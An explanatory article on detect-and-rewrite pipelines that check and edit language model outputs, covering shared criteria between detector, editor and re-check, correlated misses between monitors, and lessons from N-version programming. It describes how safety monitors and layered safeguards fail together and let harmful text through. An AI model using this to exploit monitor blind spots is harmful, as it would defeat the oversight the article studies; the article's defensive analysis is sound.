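# When the detector of unsafe AI outputs and the editor that rewrites them share the same criteria

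## How a detect-and-rewrite pipeline works

Organisations that offer a language model to the public often check its outputs before anyone reads them. The simplest response is to block a bad output, so that the user gets a refusal or nothing at all. Many systems instead use a detect-and-rewrite pipeline, in which one component checks whether the output breaks a rule, another rewrites the offending text, and the user receives the edited version. Developers use these pipelines to remove insults from chat, delete personal data and correct factual errors. Researchers in AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its operators, also replace suspicious outputs with edited ones.

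### One message, from draft to delivery

Take an invented case. A shop runs a chatbot, and a customer asks it what happened to a refund. The language model receives the question together with the shop's instructions, and it produces a draft:

> We refused your refund because you people never read the terms. If you're too stupid to use the form, ring Dana Ortiz on 555-0142.

The second sentence insults the customer and reveals an employee's name and number. The first is also contemptuous, though it contains no rude words.

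The draft goes to the *detector* (also called a monitor, guard model or classifier), which checks whether it breaks a rule. The detector often receives the customer's question too. It returns at least a verdict, and many detectors add a score, the type of violation or the offending words. The detector's *criterion* determines what counts as unsafe. It can be a written policy, a list of banned words, a set of examples labelled by people, another model, or the score above which a text counts as unsafe. Suppose the shop's detector flags "too stupid" and the phone details, but not the first sentence.

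Next comes the *editor*, which rewrites, masks or replaces the flagged output. It takes in the draft and whatever the detector reported about it, and returns a new text:

> We refused your refund because you people never read the terms. If you need help with the form, ring our support desk.

That is better, but the opening is as contemptuous as before. Unsafe content that is still in the text after editing is *residual harm*.

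Many pipelines then run a *re-check*, in which a detector checks the edited text before delivery. If the verdict is "safe", the customer gets the edited reply. If not, the system can edit again, withhold the reply or hand the case to a person. Here the shop runs its original detector again, and the reply passes because its first sentence hasn't changed.

The re-check has just made a *miss*, which means it let an unsafe output through without flagging it. The first pass would have made one too if the draft had stopped after its first sentence. A *false alarm* is the opposite error, a flag on an acceptable output. For example, the shop's detector might flag a reply that apologises because a colleague called the customer stupid. *Recall* is the share of unsafe outputs that the detector flags. If 100 of the day's 1,000 replies are unsafe and the detector flags 80 of those, its recall is 80%,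 regardless of how many false alarms it raises. The shop will have trouble calculating its recall because its logs record the flags but not the 20 misses.

*ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small working pipeline, built for a competition on removing toxicity from text in 15 languages. It first compares each sentence with a list of toxic words and tags any matches. A rewriting model then receives the tagged sentence, with an instruction to pay special attention to the tagged words. A classifier trained on sentences labelled toxic or not scores the result, and if it puts the probability of toxicity above 0.5, the text goes back for another rewrite. The pipeline therefore has two criteria, a word list that guides the editor and a set of labels with a threshold that governs the re-check. The Russian word list has 140,517 entries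 and the Hindi one 133, so the editor gets much less guidance in Hindi.

### Kinds of edit, and blocking

Designers can choose how much of a flagged text to change. The shop's draft would come out roughly as follows.

| Treatment | What the system does | What the customer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Deletes the flagged words or covers them with a tag | "… If you're [REMOVED] to use the form, ring [NAME] on [PHONE]." |
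| Local substitution | Swaps the flagged words for acceptable ones and leaves the rest alone | "… If you need help with the form, ring our support desk." |
| Full rewriting | Writes the whole message afresh, working from the draft | "Your request fell outside our refund terms. Our support desk can help you with the form." |
| Regeneration | Discards the draft and has the model answer the question again | A new reply, possibly with a different account of the refund |
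| Blocking | Withholds the draft | "Sorry, I can't help with that." |

Masking and local substitution leave the opening sentence in place because the detector didn't flag it. A full rewrite can remove a fault the detector missed if the editor's own criterion covers it.

Masking suits harms confined to a single name or number. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a safety layer for applications built on language models, offers it only for sensitive information. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, customers can have this information replaced with tags such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}, but can only block other harmful content or record its detection. Masking works less well for insults. Guardrails AI makes a software library for checking model outputs, and its *OnFail Actions* gives the example of an output that reads "damn you!". The automatic fix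 deletes the listed word and returns "you!", which is no longer a sentence and may be no friendlier.

Wang (2026) argues in *AMEND* that masking often destroys what the speaker meant, while cautious edits can leave subtle toxicity behind. Wang tested both masking and rewriting on 100 sentences from ParaDetox, a public collection that pairs toxic sentences with civil versions written by people. A result scored well if it contained no word from a list of toxic terms, shared many words with the human version and read fluently. Masking scored 0.28 and Wang's rewriting system scored 0.66, though part of that gap arises because the fluency score deducts points for marks like [REMOVED]. About 12% of the rewrites still contained a listed word, and that figure leaves out any contempt expressed in ordinary language, which a word list cannot detect.

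Small edits are often enough by the system's own criteria. Wang's system writes three candidate rewrites of each sentence: one that replaces only the toxic words, one that changes the tone, and one that paraphrases the whole sentence. In 276 decisions, it chose the word replacement 57% of the time, the change of tone 36%, and the paraphrase 7%.

Local substitution can still change what a text is about. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) presents a guard model, LLaDA-Guard, that hides the words of a text one at a time and measures how far its unsafe score moves. It then blanks out the words that matter most and fills the gaps with words that fit a safe text. A different guard model judges the result, and the process repeats until that judge accepts the text or the allowance of edits runs out. One request in the tests asked for "the best ways to cause the end of the world". It came out as a request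 for the best ways to "understand the concept of the universe". The new request is harmless, but nobody made it. (LLaDA-Guard edits users' prompts in these tests, not model outputs.)

Substitution is more reliable when the right answer exists outside the pipeline. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a preview feature that compares a model's output with the customer's source documents. If the output reads "The patient name is Kevin" and the source gives the name as Jane, the feature changes it to Jane. The feature uses the source document as its criterion, so if the document is wrong, the correction will be wrong too.

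Regeneration can happen with or without an explanation of what went wrong. In the Guardrails AI library, a developer can choose to have the model prompted again, and the failed check generates the new prompt, which includes the requirement the output did not meet (Guardrails AI, *Error and Remediation*). That information appears to help. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested repairs on 426 outputs that had scored below 7 out of 10 on its evaluator, allowing up to three attempts for each. Regeneration without feedback brought 49.1% up to the passing score, compared with 60.3% when the original model received the evaluator's comments. A separate safety-tuned model, rewriting from the same kind of comments, reached 96.9%, but usefulness fell from 4.70 to 3.65 on a five-point scale.

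The same evaluator failed the outputs and later decided when they had passed, so these percentages measure agreement with that evaluator rather than the absence of harm. It scores eight qualities, including transparency and inclusivity, and most of them are not about harm. Only 0.9% of all the outputs in the study failed on safety. The loss of usefulness is better supported, because a different model judged it by different standards.

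Blocking avoids most of these problems, but the user loses whatever was good in the message. The shop's customer, for example, needed to know that the refund had been refused. Unlike the four edits, blocking means that once the detector flags a text, the system delivers no answer, edited or new, that could be unsafe. With editing, the system normally still delivers an answer after a flag, and the safety of that answer depends on the editor and the re-check as well as the detector.

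### Rephrased chat on Roblox

Roblox, a gaming platform with millions of daily users, many of them children, launched a feature of this kind in March 2026. It rephrases some of the forbidden chat messages that Roblox's filters previously replaced with a row of hash marks. In the example from Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility*, a player types "Hurry tf up!" and other players see "Hurry up!".

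At launch, Roblox's rephrasing feature covered only profanity, and only in game chat between age-checked users in similar age groups and their approved contacts. Other safety measures still apply to more serious behaviour. Everyone in the chat gets a notice that the text has been rephrased, and the sender also sees what was not allowed. A rephrased message still counts as a violation, so a player who keeps swearing faces the same penalties as before.

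The last two rules matter because Roblox edits messages written by people, who can be misled or disciplined, whereas the shop's pipeline edits a model's drafts, which have no human author. If Roblox left out the notice, it would be changing a child's words without telling the child or the friends reading them.

The filter behind the feature has three parts. A set of rules lets Roblox block new kinds of forbidden content within minutes, for instance after a news event. Specialised models, trained with the help of a larger model on real and simulated messages, handle chat in real time. They detect known words well but are poor at classifying new ones. Messages they can't classify with confidence go to very large models that can use more context. This third part is new, and Roblox credits the combined system with a twentyfold reduction in missed messages that share or ask for personal information.

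That is a large improvement if it holds up, though Roblox gives neither the starting rate nor the method of counting. It also concerns only detection, and neither announcement gives a figure for how often a rephrased message still contains something offensive or changes what the player meant. Roblox concedes that it "won't always rephrase things perfectly". Only uncertain cases go to the large models, so a message that a specialised model wrongly passes with confidence would never reach them.

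### SafeGPT and the human reviewer

Some designs involve a person only when needed. In *SafeGPT*, Desai, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose a system for companies whose employees use language models at work. It applies one set of checks to what goes into the model and another to what comes out.

The first set of checks covers what employees type. Pattern matching looks for strings such as card numbers and access keys. A second stage uses context to recognise the names of customers and projects, and a third compares the prompt with a map of the company's internal documents. SafeGPT blocks high-risk prompts, asks the employee to confirm medium-risk ones, and replaces low-risk details with a placeholder such as [REDACTED:PROJECT_CODE].

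On the output side, SafeGPT uses classifiers to detect abusive or discriminatory language and breaches of company policy or of rules such as those on health privacy. It also checks facts when trusted sources are available. When it finds a violation, it rephrases the text or regenerates it under extra constraints. The case goes to a human reviewer only if that fails.

This order makes sense because people are slow and most violations are presumably routine. But it means that reviewers see only the failures the software detects. The shop's edited reply passed the re-check with its contemptuous opening intact, so it would go straight to the customer.

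SafeGPT's test results are weak support for the design. Desai and colleagues report in their introduction 87% recall, false alarms on fewer than 12% of acceptable prompts, and no leaks in end-to-end testing, but the figures in their results tables are worse. On a synthetic set of prompts containing personal data, recall was 70%, and SafeGPT let through 18 of 60 unsafe prompts, compared with 20 for simple pattern matching. On synthetic business scenarios, recall was 68%, and SafeGPT flagged 79% of the acceptable prompts, which they describe as a deliberate preference for over-blocking. They also report that the output side repaired 84% of violations. Because the evidence is inconsistent and mostly from synthetic data, SafeGPT is better treated as a clear example of the rewrite-first order than as proof that it works.

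### One set of policies for every step

Roblox and SafeGPT each combine several sources of judgement about what is unsafe. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the whole pipeline around a single store of policies.

Their detector, which they call an assessor, takes in the user's question and the model's response. It returns a verdict and, for each policy in the store, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the response matches that kind of violation. If the verdict is "safe", the user gets the response. If it is "unsafe", the system picks the policies with the highest numbers and gives their wording to the editor, along with the question and the response. The editor rewrites the response, and the same assessor judges the new version against the same store. This cycle can repeat up to a fixed limit. If the response still fails at the limit, the user gets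 a refusal instead.

Bei and colleagues present this reuse as the main advantage of the design, and it does help keep several components in line with one policy. But suppose the shop adopts it and nothing in the policy store covers a sentence like "you people never read the terms". The assessor gives the sentence low scores, the editor receives no policy about it, and the second assessment has no more information than the first. What happens to unsafe text, and how often, when every step takes its definition of "unsafe" from the same source?

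## What the detector and the editor can share, and why designers share it

A *shared criterion* is one that at least two of the three steps (the detector, the editor and the re-check) take from the same source. The source can be a set of labelled examples, a trained model, a number in a settings file or, as in PolicyMem, a store of policies. Each kind of source passes a different kind of error to the steps that use it.

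| What the components share | Error it carries forward | In the shop's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text and category list | A gap or a vague rule | No rule covers contempt without rude words, so no step looks for it |
| Training labels | The labellers' mistakes and blind spots | Labellers marked "you people never read the terms" as acceptable, and both components learned from that |
| Model weights | A misreading of the text | The model takes a sarcastic apology at face value, both when it checks and when it rewrites |
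| Marked words passed to the editor | Anything the detector did not mark | The editor changes "too stupid" and leaves the opening sentence |
| Threshold | Harm that scores just below it | A sentence scoring 0.48 passes before and after editing, because the limit is 0.5 |
| The detector, reused for the re-check | Any miss that survives the edit | The opening sentence passes twice |

Components that share a model usually share its training labels too. Separate rows are still useful because the remedies differ. For example, a better policy won't help when the model misinterprets a sentence.

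A gap in the policy is hard to notice from inside the pipeline because every component can follow the rules while harm still gets through. *ConsisGuard* (2026), which trains a guard model to reason from written safety rules, does not treat those rules as exhaustive and acknowledges that incomplete or ambiguous ones may still lead to failures.

The effect of reusing a detector and its threshold is easier to observe. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, tested such a pipeline on 1,250 English conversations. Trained annotators had written the prompts to cover sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety filter rated the severity of each response. An editor rewrote any response rated medium or above once, and the same filter then checked the rewrite at the same threshold. People judged 46 of the original responses harmful,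 but the filter flagged only 16 of those. The other 30 reached the user without a second check, because the pipeline rechecks only rewrites. Hu and colleagues state that the second pass guarantees consistency with the filter, not safety.

### Presidio: two modules joined by a list of marks

Presidio, Microsoft's toolkit for removing personal data, shares very little between its components. Its analyzer finds names, phone numbers and similar details, and a separate anonymizer replaces them. The analyzer uses a set of recognizers, some rule-based and others trained models. Users can also add a deny list of terms that always count as personal data and an allow list of terms that never do.

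The anonymizer has no such criteria. It receives the text and a list of marks, each with a start position, an end position, a type such as PERSON and a confidence score. It replaces, masks, deletes, hashes or encrypts the text between those positions.

Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* illustrates this with a message in which Inigo Montoya gives his name and a phone number. If the analyzer has marked only "Inigo", the anonymizer replaces that word with a NAME tag and leaves the surname and phone number in place. The anonymizer has worked correctly, but the message still identifies its sender. It follows fixed rules when marks overlap, such as keeping the longer mark if one contains the other, but it never adds a mark, so everything the analyzer misses stays in the text. Microsoft tells users that any method of identifying personal data makes errors, with a trade-off between misses and false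 alarms.

This narrow connection lets developers replace the analyzer without changing the anonymizer, because the marks can come from any detector. They can also write the marks by hand to test the anonymizer with a perfect list. When a name leaks, they can check the marks to see which module failed.

### LLaDA-Guard: one model finds the words and fills the gaps

LLaDA-Guard has no such boundary, because the same model finds the risky words and writes their replacements. It is the guard model from *Safety Reconstructed* that turned a request about ending the world into one about understanding the universe.

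LLaDA-Guard is a masked diffusion language model, which means that it learns by filling in hidden words from the visible words on both sides. (Most language models learn to predict the next word from the words before it.) Its training texts carry a label, "safe" or "unsafe", so it learns which words tend to fill a gap under each label. To judge a text, it hides parts of it and estimates how probable the hidden words are under each label:

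> score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A positive score means the label "unsafe" explains the text better than "safe" does. LLaDA-Guard uses this score to pick out the risky words, hiding each in turn. With the label set to "safe", it then fills the gaps.

The same learned associations therefore determine which words look dangerous and which replacements look harmless. If the training labels treated contempt as safe, nothing would train LLaDA-Guard to remove a contemptuous phrase or avoid writing one. *Safety Reconstructed* acknowledges that the model inherits the label noise and policy assumptions of its training data. Hiding one word at a time can also fail to single out either of two insults in a sentence, because the insult that remains may be enough to keep the score high.

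Qwen3Guard, a model from another developer, decides when the rewriting stops, and its verdicts are also used to measure success. The reported success rate of 60.7% is therefore the rate at which Qwen3Guard accepted a rewrite within the edit limit. It is an average over three sets of prompts, on which the rates were 99%, 55% and 17%. *Safety Reconstructed* describes the experiment as a proof of concept.

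The tests also suggest that using one model both to choose which words to remove and to fill the gaps adds little by itself. LLaDA-Guard always filled the gaps, but in some runs one of 12 other guard models chose the words. Those models ranked words by attention, a rough indication of which words a model draws on for its verdict. The best of them, WildGuard, gave a success rate of 52.1%. LLaDA-Guard reached 53.0% when it also ranked words by attention, and 60.7% when it ranked them by hiding them one at a time. The better search method therefore added nearly eight percentage points, compared with about one from using the same model for both jobs. However, that method needs a model that can score text with gaps in it, which favours LLaDA-Guard's design. Using the same model to choose the words and judge the result didn't help either. When Qwen3Guard did both, the success rate was 48.1%.

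### The IBM framework: separate components with a common origin

*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work more cleanly, though its components have much in common underneath. The framework, developed mainly at IBM Research, starts with a language model from IBM's Granite family and leaves its weights unchanged. It adds *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that the system switches on for a particular job.

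One adapter, the router, acts as the detector. It reads a response and, if it finds harm, picks one of six types: general harm, profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour or violence. The system then switches on the adapter for that type, which rewrites the response. If the router finds no harm, the user gets the original.

Each training example needed a question, a harmful answer, a safe answer and the name of the harm. The questions and answers came from three public datasets, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA, which contain both safe and harmful answers to the same questions. The datasets' labels did not fit the six categories, so Campbell and colleagues used Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, to relabel everything. The router learned what to detect from these labels, which also determined which examples each correcting adapter learned from. The adapters learned to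 imitate the wording of the datasets' safe answers, so the editor had at least one source of guidance that the router lacked.

Granite Guardian's labels have their own limits. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes training a Granite model further, partly on the judgements of 18 annotators, all based in the United States. In one round, people labelled the 1,000 examples on which an early version of Granite Guardian was least confident. This made good use of the annotators' time, but it would have left out mistakes the model made with confidence. According to IBM, the model was trained and tested only in English, so its labels may be unreliable in other languages.

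#### Why Campbell and colleagues call the tasks independent

Training minimises a single number, the sum of two losses:

> L(ω, θ) = r(ω) + q(θ)

Here ω stands for the router's weights and θ for those of the correcting adapters. The routing loss, r, rises when the router picks a harm other than the labeled one. The correction loss, q, rises when the rewrite departs from the safe answer. Since θ does not appear in r, the router gets the same training signal whether or not the adapters are learning alongside it.

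Campbell and colleagues checked this by training the system in three ways. In the first, they trained the router while holding finished adapters fixed. In the second, they trained the adapters first, then both together. In the third, they trained everything from scratch. The routing scores were similar each time, which they attribute to the two tasks being independent.

They are right about the training, but that doesn't mean the router and the adapters make independent mistakes. Both depend on Granite Guardian's labels and run on the same base model, and the adapters correct an output only when the router triggers them.

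Some labelling mistakes would do little damage. If Granite Guardian always labels a certain slur as profanity, the router will send it to the profanity adapter, which was trained on the same slur. Labelling a harmful response harmless does more damage, because a router trained on that label will let similar responses through without running any adapter.

#### What the scores measure

The router's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, is above 80%. The test treats Granite Guardian's labels as the correct answers, so the score measures how well the router reproduces those labels.

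Padhi and colleagues compared a slightly earlier version of Granite Guardian with the human labels in BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, and its F1 score was about 78% on both. They tested only whether it could identify harmful responses, under the datasets' own definitions, so these scores can't be combined with the router's. Still, a router could match Granite Guardian's labels perfectly and disagree with the human labels fairly often. Gemma 12b, a Google model that wasn't trained on Granite Guardian's labels, did about as well as the router on two of the three datasets, which suggests that those labels don't just reflect a quirk of IBM's models.

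To evaluate the rewrites, Campbell and colleagues used judges from two other model families, Llama and Mixtral. Each judge compared a rewrite with the original response, using the criteria for the relevant harm. This avoids the shared weights, but the judges still use the same harm categories. A rewrite also only has to be judged better than a response that was probably harmful. The two judges applied the criteria differently. In one configuration, Llama preferred the rewrite in 86% of comparisons on sexual content from SafeRLHF, while Mixtral preferred it in 48%.

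Campbell and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework corrects only one harm per response, while real responses may contain several. A reply that swears at a customer and then threatens them would go to the profanity adapter or the violence adapter, but not both. The router runs once per reply, so it would not flag any harm the chosen adapter left behind.

### The case for sharing

Despite these risks, designers have good reasons to share, and one is to save computation. A pipeline of separate models has to load each one, and each has to process the whole conversation before it can act. IBM's adapters reuse calculations that the base model has already stored. In tests, the delay before the first word of output stayed constant as a conversation grew, whereas it kept rising with ordinary adapters. Based on earlier work, Campbell and colleagues expect their method to run 7 to 20 times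 faster. The saving disappears if the adapters check text from a different model. A single base model that writes the response, checks it for harm and rewrites it therefore needs the least computation.

Sharing also helps the editor fix what the detector flagged. Hu and colleagues tuned their rewriting instructions separately for each filter they tested. When the pipeline blocked flagged responses, it withheld 120 of the 1,250 total responses. When it rewrote them instead, it withheld 3, and people judged all 117 delivered rewrites safe and relevant. The share of conversations that ended with a safe, relevant answer rose from 86% to 95%.

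That is a gain for users, but it is limited evidence of improved safety. Human labelers judged only 16 of the 120 flagged responses harmful, so most of the rewrites started from acceptable text. The 30 harmful responses that the filter missed reached users under both designs.

A shared policy also lets an operator update the definition of harm in one place, which is useful because these definitions change often. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), which introduces a guard model from Roblox, points out that definitions differ between companies, products and uses, and change with cultural norms and regulation. Yet many guard models learn a single definition. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard models, whose developers trained and tested each one within a particular list of harms. Changing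 the definition for such a model may mean retraining it.

*SingGuard* (2026) describes an alternative, a guard model that reads the current rules each time it runs. An operator can add, narrow or drop a rule by changing the text, and if the editor reads the same text, the change applies to both components at once. Granite Guardian also accepts criteria written by the user, although IBM says these need testing.

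Without a common source, the detector's and the editor's criteria can diverge, and even small differences in wording can cause trouble. Padhi and colleagues told their annotators that profanity meant "Use of offensive language, insults, or curse words". Campbell and colleagues gave their comparison models a narrower definition, mainly swearing and crude expressions, that excluded slurs against particular groups. Suppose the shop gives the broad definition to its detector and the narrow one to its editor. The detector flags "too stupid to use the form" as profanity. The editor finds no swear words and returns the sentence unchanged. The re-check uses the broad definition again and rejects the reply. After a few rounds the shop withholds the message, so the customer never hears about the refund.

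Now suppose the shop swaps the definitions. The detector lets the insult through, and the editor never runs. But if the reply also contains a swear word, the detector flags the reply, and the editor, whose definition is broader, can remove the insult too. So a difference between the two criteria can cause a pointless block, but it can also let the editor fix something the detector missed.

A difference in criteria also leaves evidence. In the blocked case, the shop's logs would record the same reply going back and forth between the editor and the re-check, and someone could work out why. If all the components had the same gap, the logs would contain only a reply that passed.

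## How much a second check adds when both miss the same cases

Suppose the shop's detector has a recall of 92%, so it misses 8% of unsafe replies. The shop adds a second detector with the same recall, runs both on every reply, and sends a reply to the editor if either one flags it. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one detector makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, only 0.64% of unsafe replies (8% of 8%) will get past both. The misses are not independent when both detectors follow a policy that has a gap. Detectors that share no criterion can also miss the same replies, because some replies are harder to judge than others.

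### The formula for joint misses

Let a(x) be the probability that the first check misses an unsafe output x, and b(x) the probability that the second check misses it. A finished detector usually gives the same result each time it is run on the same text, so these probabilities come from variation in how it could have been built. With other labellers or another base model, its developers would have built a somewhat different detector. So a(x) is the share of those possible detectors that would miss x, and it measures how difficult x is for that way of building a detector.

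Now suppose the developers build the two checks separately, so that for any given output the result of one gives no information about the result of the other. Both then miss x with probability a(x) × b(x). Averaging over all unsafe outputs, with common ones counting for more, gives:

> P(both miss) = E[a·b] = E[a]·E[b] + Cov(a, b)

E stands for the average, so E[a]·E[b] is the product of the two overall miss rates, or 0.64% in the shop's case. The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if outputs that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

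Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the case where both checks find the same outputs difficult, so that a and b are equal. The covariance is then the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative and is zero only if every output is equally difficult. They illustrate this with two coins that don't influence each other but are tossed under the same conditions. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% of the time under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, not 25%.

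Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the difficult cases to differ between two development methods. When they do differ, joint failures become rarer, and in theory they can be rarer than independence predicts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review this work in *Modelling software design diversity* and see no way to justify assuming that joint failures in a real system will be rarer than independence predicts.

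Suppose that for each detector, 90% of the shop's unsafe replies are easy, with a 2% chance of a miss, and 10% are difficult, with a 62% chance. Each detector still misses 8% overall (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 62%). The share that both miss depends on how many replies are difficult for both.

| Relation between the two detectors | Both miss | Per 10,000 unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| No difficult replies in common | 0.28% | 28 |
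| Independent misses | 0.64% | 64 |
| Half of each detector's difficult replies in common | 2.1% | 208 |
| All difficult replies in common | 3.9% | 388 |
| Second detector is an exact copy of the first | 8% | 800 |

If the two checks have all their difficult replies in common, the chance that both miss a reply is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.62² = 0.0388. If they have none in common, it is 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.62 = 0.0028. The formula doesn't apply to the exact copy, because its verdict on a given reply always matches the original's.

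The second detector does much worse than the 0.64% figure would imply because the replies that the first detector misses tend to be difficult. About 78% of them come from the difficult tenth. The second detector misses nearly half of them, instead of 8%. It still cuts the number of unsafe replies that get through by about half, which may well make it worth using.

A second detector's independence helps little if the detector is inaccurate. One that missed half of all unsafe replies at random would be fully independent of the first, but 4.0% of unsafe replies would still get past both. That is slightly more than would get past if the second detector were the accurate one that struggles with the same replies as the first. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, where two versions from one good development method can be more reliable than a pair that includes a very different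 but less reliable version.

How the system combines the verdicts also matters. Suppose the shop uses three detectors that find the same replies difficult, and flags a reply only if at least two of them object. If their errors were independent, the panel would miss 1.8% of unsafe replies, but it misses 6.9%. Under the same majority rule, five detectors miss 7.2%, and the figure approaches 10% as more are added, which is worse than a single detector. Each detector misses a difficult reply 62% of the time, so a majority becomes more likely to miss it as the panel grows. Eckhardt and Lee found this effect in redundant software, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that consulting more language-model judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass if they share blind spots.

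*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that varying difficulty accounted for most of the overlap in failures between different defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules.

### What the re-check can and cannot catch

For a pipeline that re-checks only edited texts, edits once and withholds anything the re-check rejects, the share of unsafe outputs that end in an unsafe delivery is:

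> unsafe delivered = m + (1 − m)·e·r

Here m is the detector's miss rate, e is the share of flagged unsafe outputs that are still unsafe after editing, and r is the share of those failed edits that the re-check passes.

If the detector misses 8% of unsafe outputs and the editor fails to fix 10% of those flagged, then out of 10,000 unsafe outputs, 800 go straight to users and 920 of the 9,200 flagged are still unsafe after editing. If the re-check passes 8% of those failed edits, about 74 more reach users, for a total of about 874. If it passes 60%, 552 more reach users, for a total of 1,352.

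The miss rates r and m need not be equal, even though the same detector does both jobs. The rate m describes ordinary unsafe outputs, while r describes those the editor failed to fix. An editor that works from the detector's marks will mostly remove what the detector can detect, so the remaining harm is likely to be the kind it misses, like the contemptuous opening of the shop's reply. An operator therefore has to measure r on failed edits.

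Even a perfect re-check, with r at zero, would not reduce the 800 original misses. That would take a better detector or a second one that also reads unflagged outputs. With a second detector, the formula for joint misses applies to the 800: both would miss 388 if the same cases were difficult for them, compared with 64 if their misses were independent. The newly caught outputs would then go to the editor, which would fail on some of them. Reading everything twice also takes more computation and adds the second detector's false alarms to the first's.

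In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the filter missed 30 of 46 harmful responses, so m was 65%. All of the harm that reached users came from those misses, so improving the editor or the re-check could not have prevented any of it.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same question decades earlier. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system takes the majority answer. Airbus flight controls and several railway signalling systems have used diverse software. The promised reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

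In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data, evaluate 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each entered the experiment after passing its own set of 200 random tests.

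Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests. On each test they compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program that had been run on several million tests, and they counted any difference as a failure.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

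Some of the shared mistakes were simple. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of all faults affected two or more programs, and the common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved both universities.

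Proponents of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The study covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, mostly by people with less than a year of programming work outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson say in the original paper that the result may not extend to other programs.

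Redundancy was still useful despite this result. According to Littlewood and colleagues, voting groups of three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee that a particular system will be more reliable.

### Programs written by language models

N-version programming stayed rare because hiring several teams to write the same program was expensive. Language models can now write dozens of versions cheaply, which has revived interest in whether the versions fail on the same inputs.

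In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects programs. They used the original specification with 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

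The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same set of 419 tests. The main mistake was again geometric. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same tests, so switching programming language gave little protection.

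Voting reduced failures here too. The average number fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. The worst case fell no further because, in any group with two of the 18 programs that share the mistake, those two outvote the third on all 419 tests.

A broader study suggests that this wasn't a peculiarity of one old missile problem. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected solutions to 224 programming-contest problems from twelve models. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they let groups of three or five vote. They then calculated how much of the improvement expected under independence the groups had achieved:

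> redundancy effectiveness = actual gain in reliability ÷ gain expected under independence

Reliability here means the share of cases in which a program, or a voting group, passes every test for its problem. Average reliability was 0.88 for a single program and 0.91 for a group of five. Groups of three achieved 43% of the reliability gain expected if their programs failed independently, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, these figures fell to 27% and 24%.

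Using different models reduced the overlap most, while changing the instructions made almost no difference. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.69 in groups of five. No combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. An operator with one strong detector and several weak ones therefore has reason to test the strong one alone before paying for a panel. The study left out the largest frontier models. Its stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, but repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

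Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used totals, such as the size of a grid, and did not account for how its contents were arranged. Similarly, two moderation detectors might miss different contemptuous sentences in a test set because neither has learned to recognise contempt without rude words. Their misses would barely overlap in the test, but both could miss the next contemptuous sentence.

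*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that when language models check each other's work, layers that fail for the same reasons provide little more protection than a single layer.

### When the specification is unclear

A policy guides a detector roughly as a specification guides a program. If either is ambiguous, whoever implements it has to choose an interpretation. People with similar training, or copies of the same model, will often choose the same one. If the author meant something else, all the versions will be wrong on the same cases, and comparing them won't reveal those errors.

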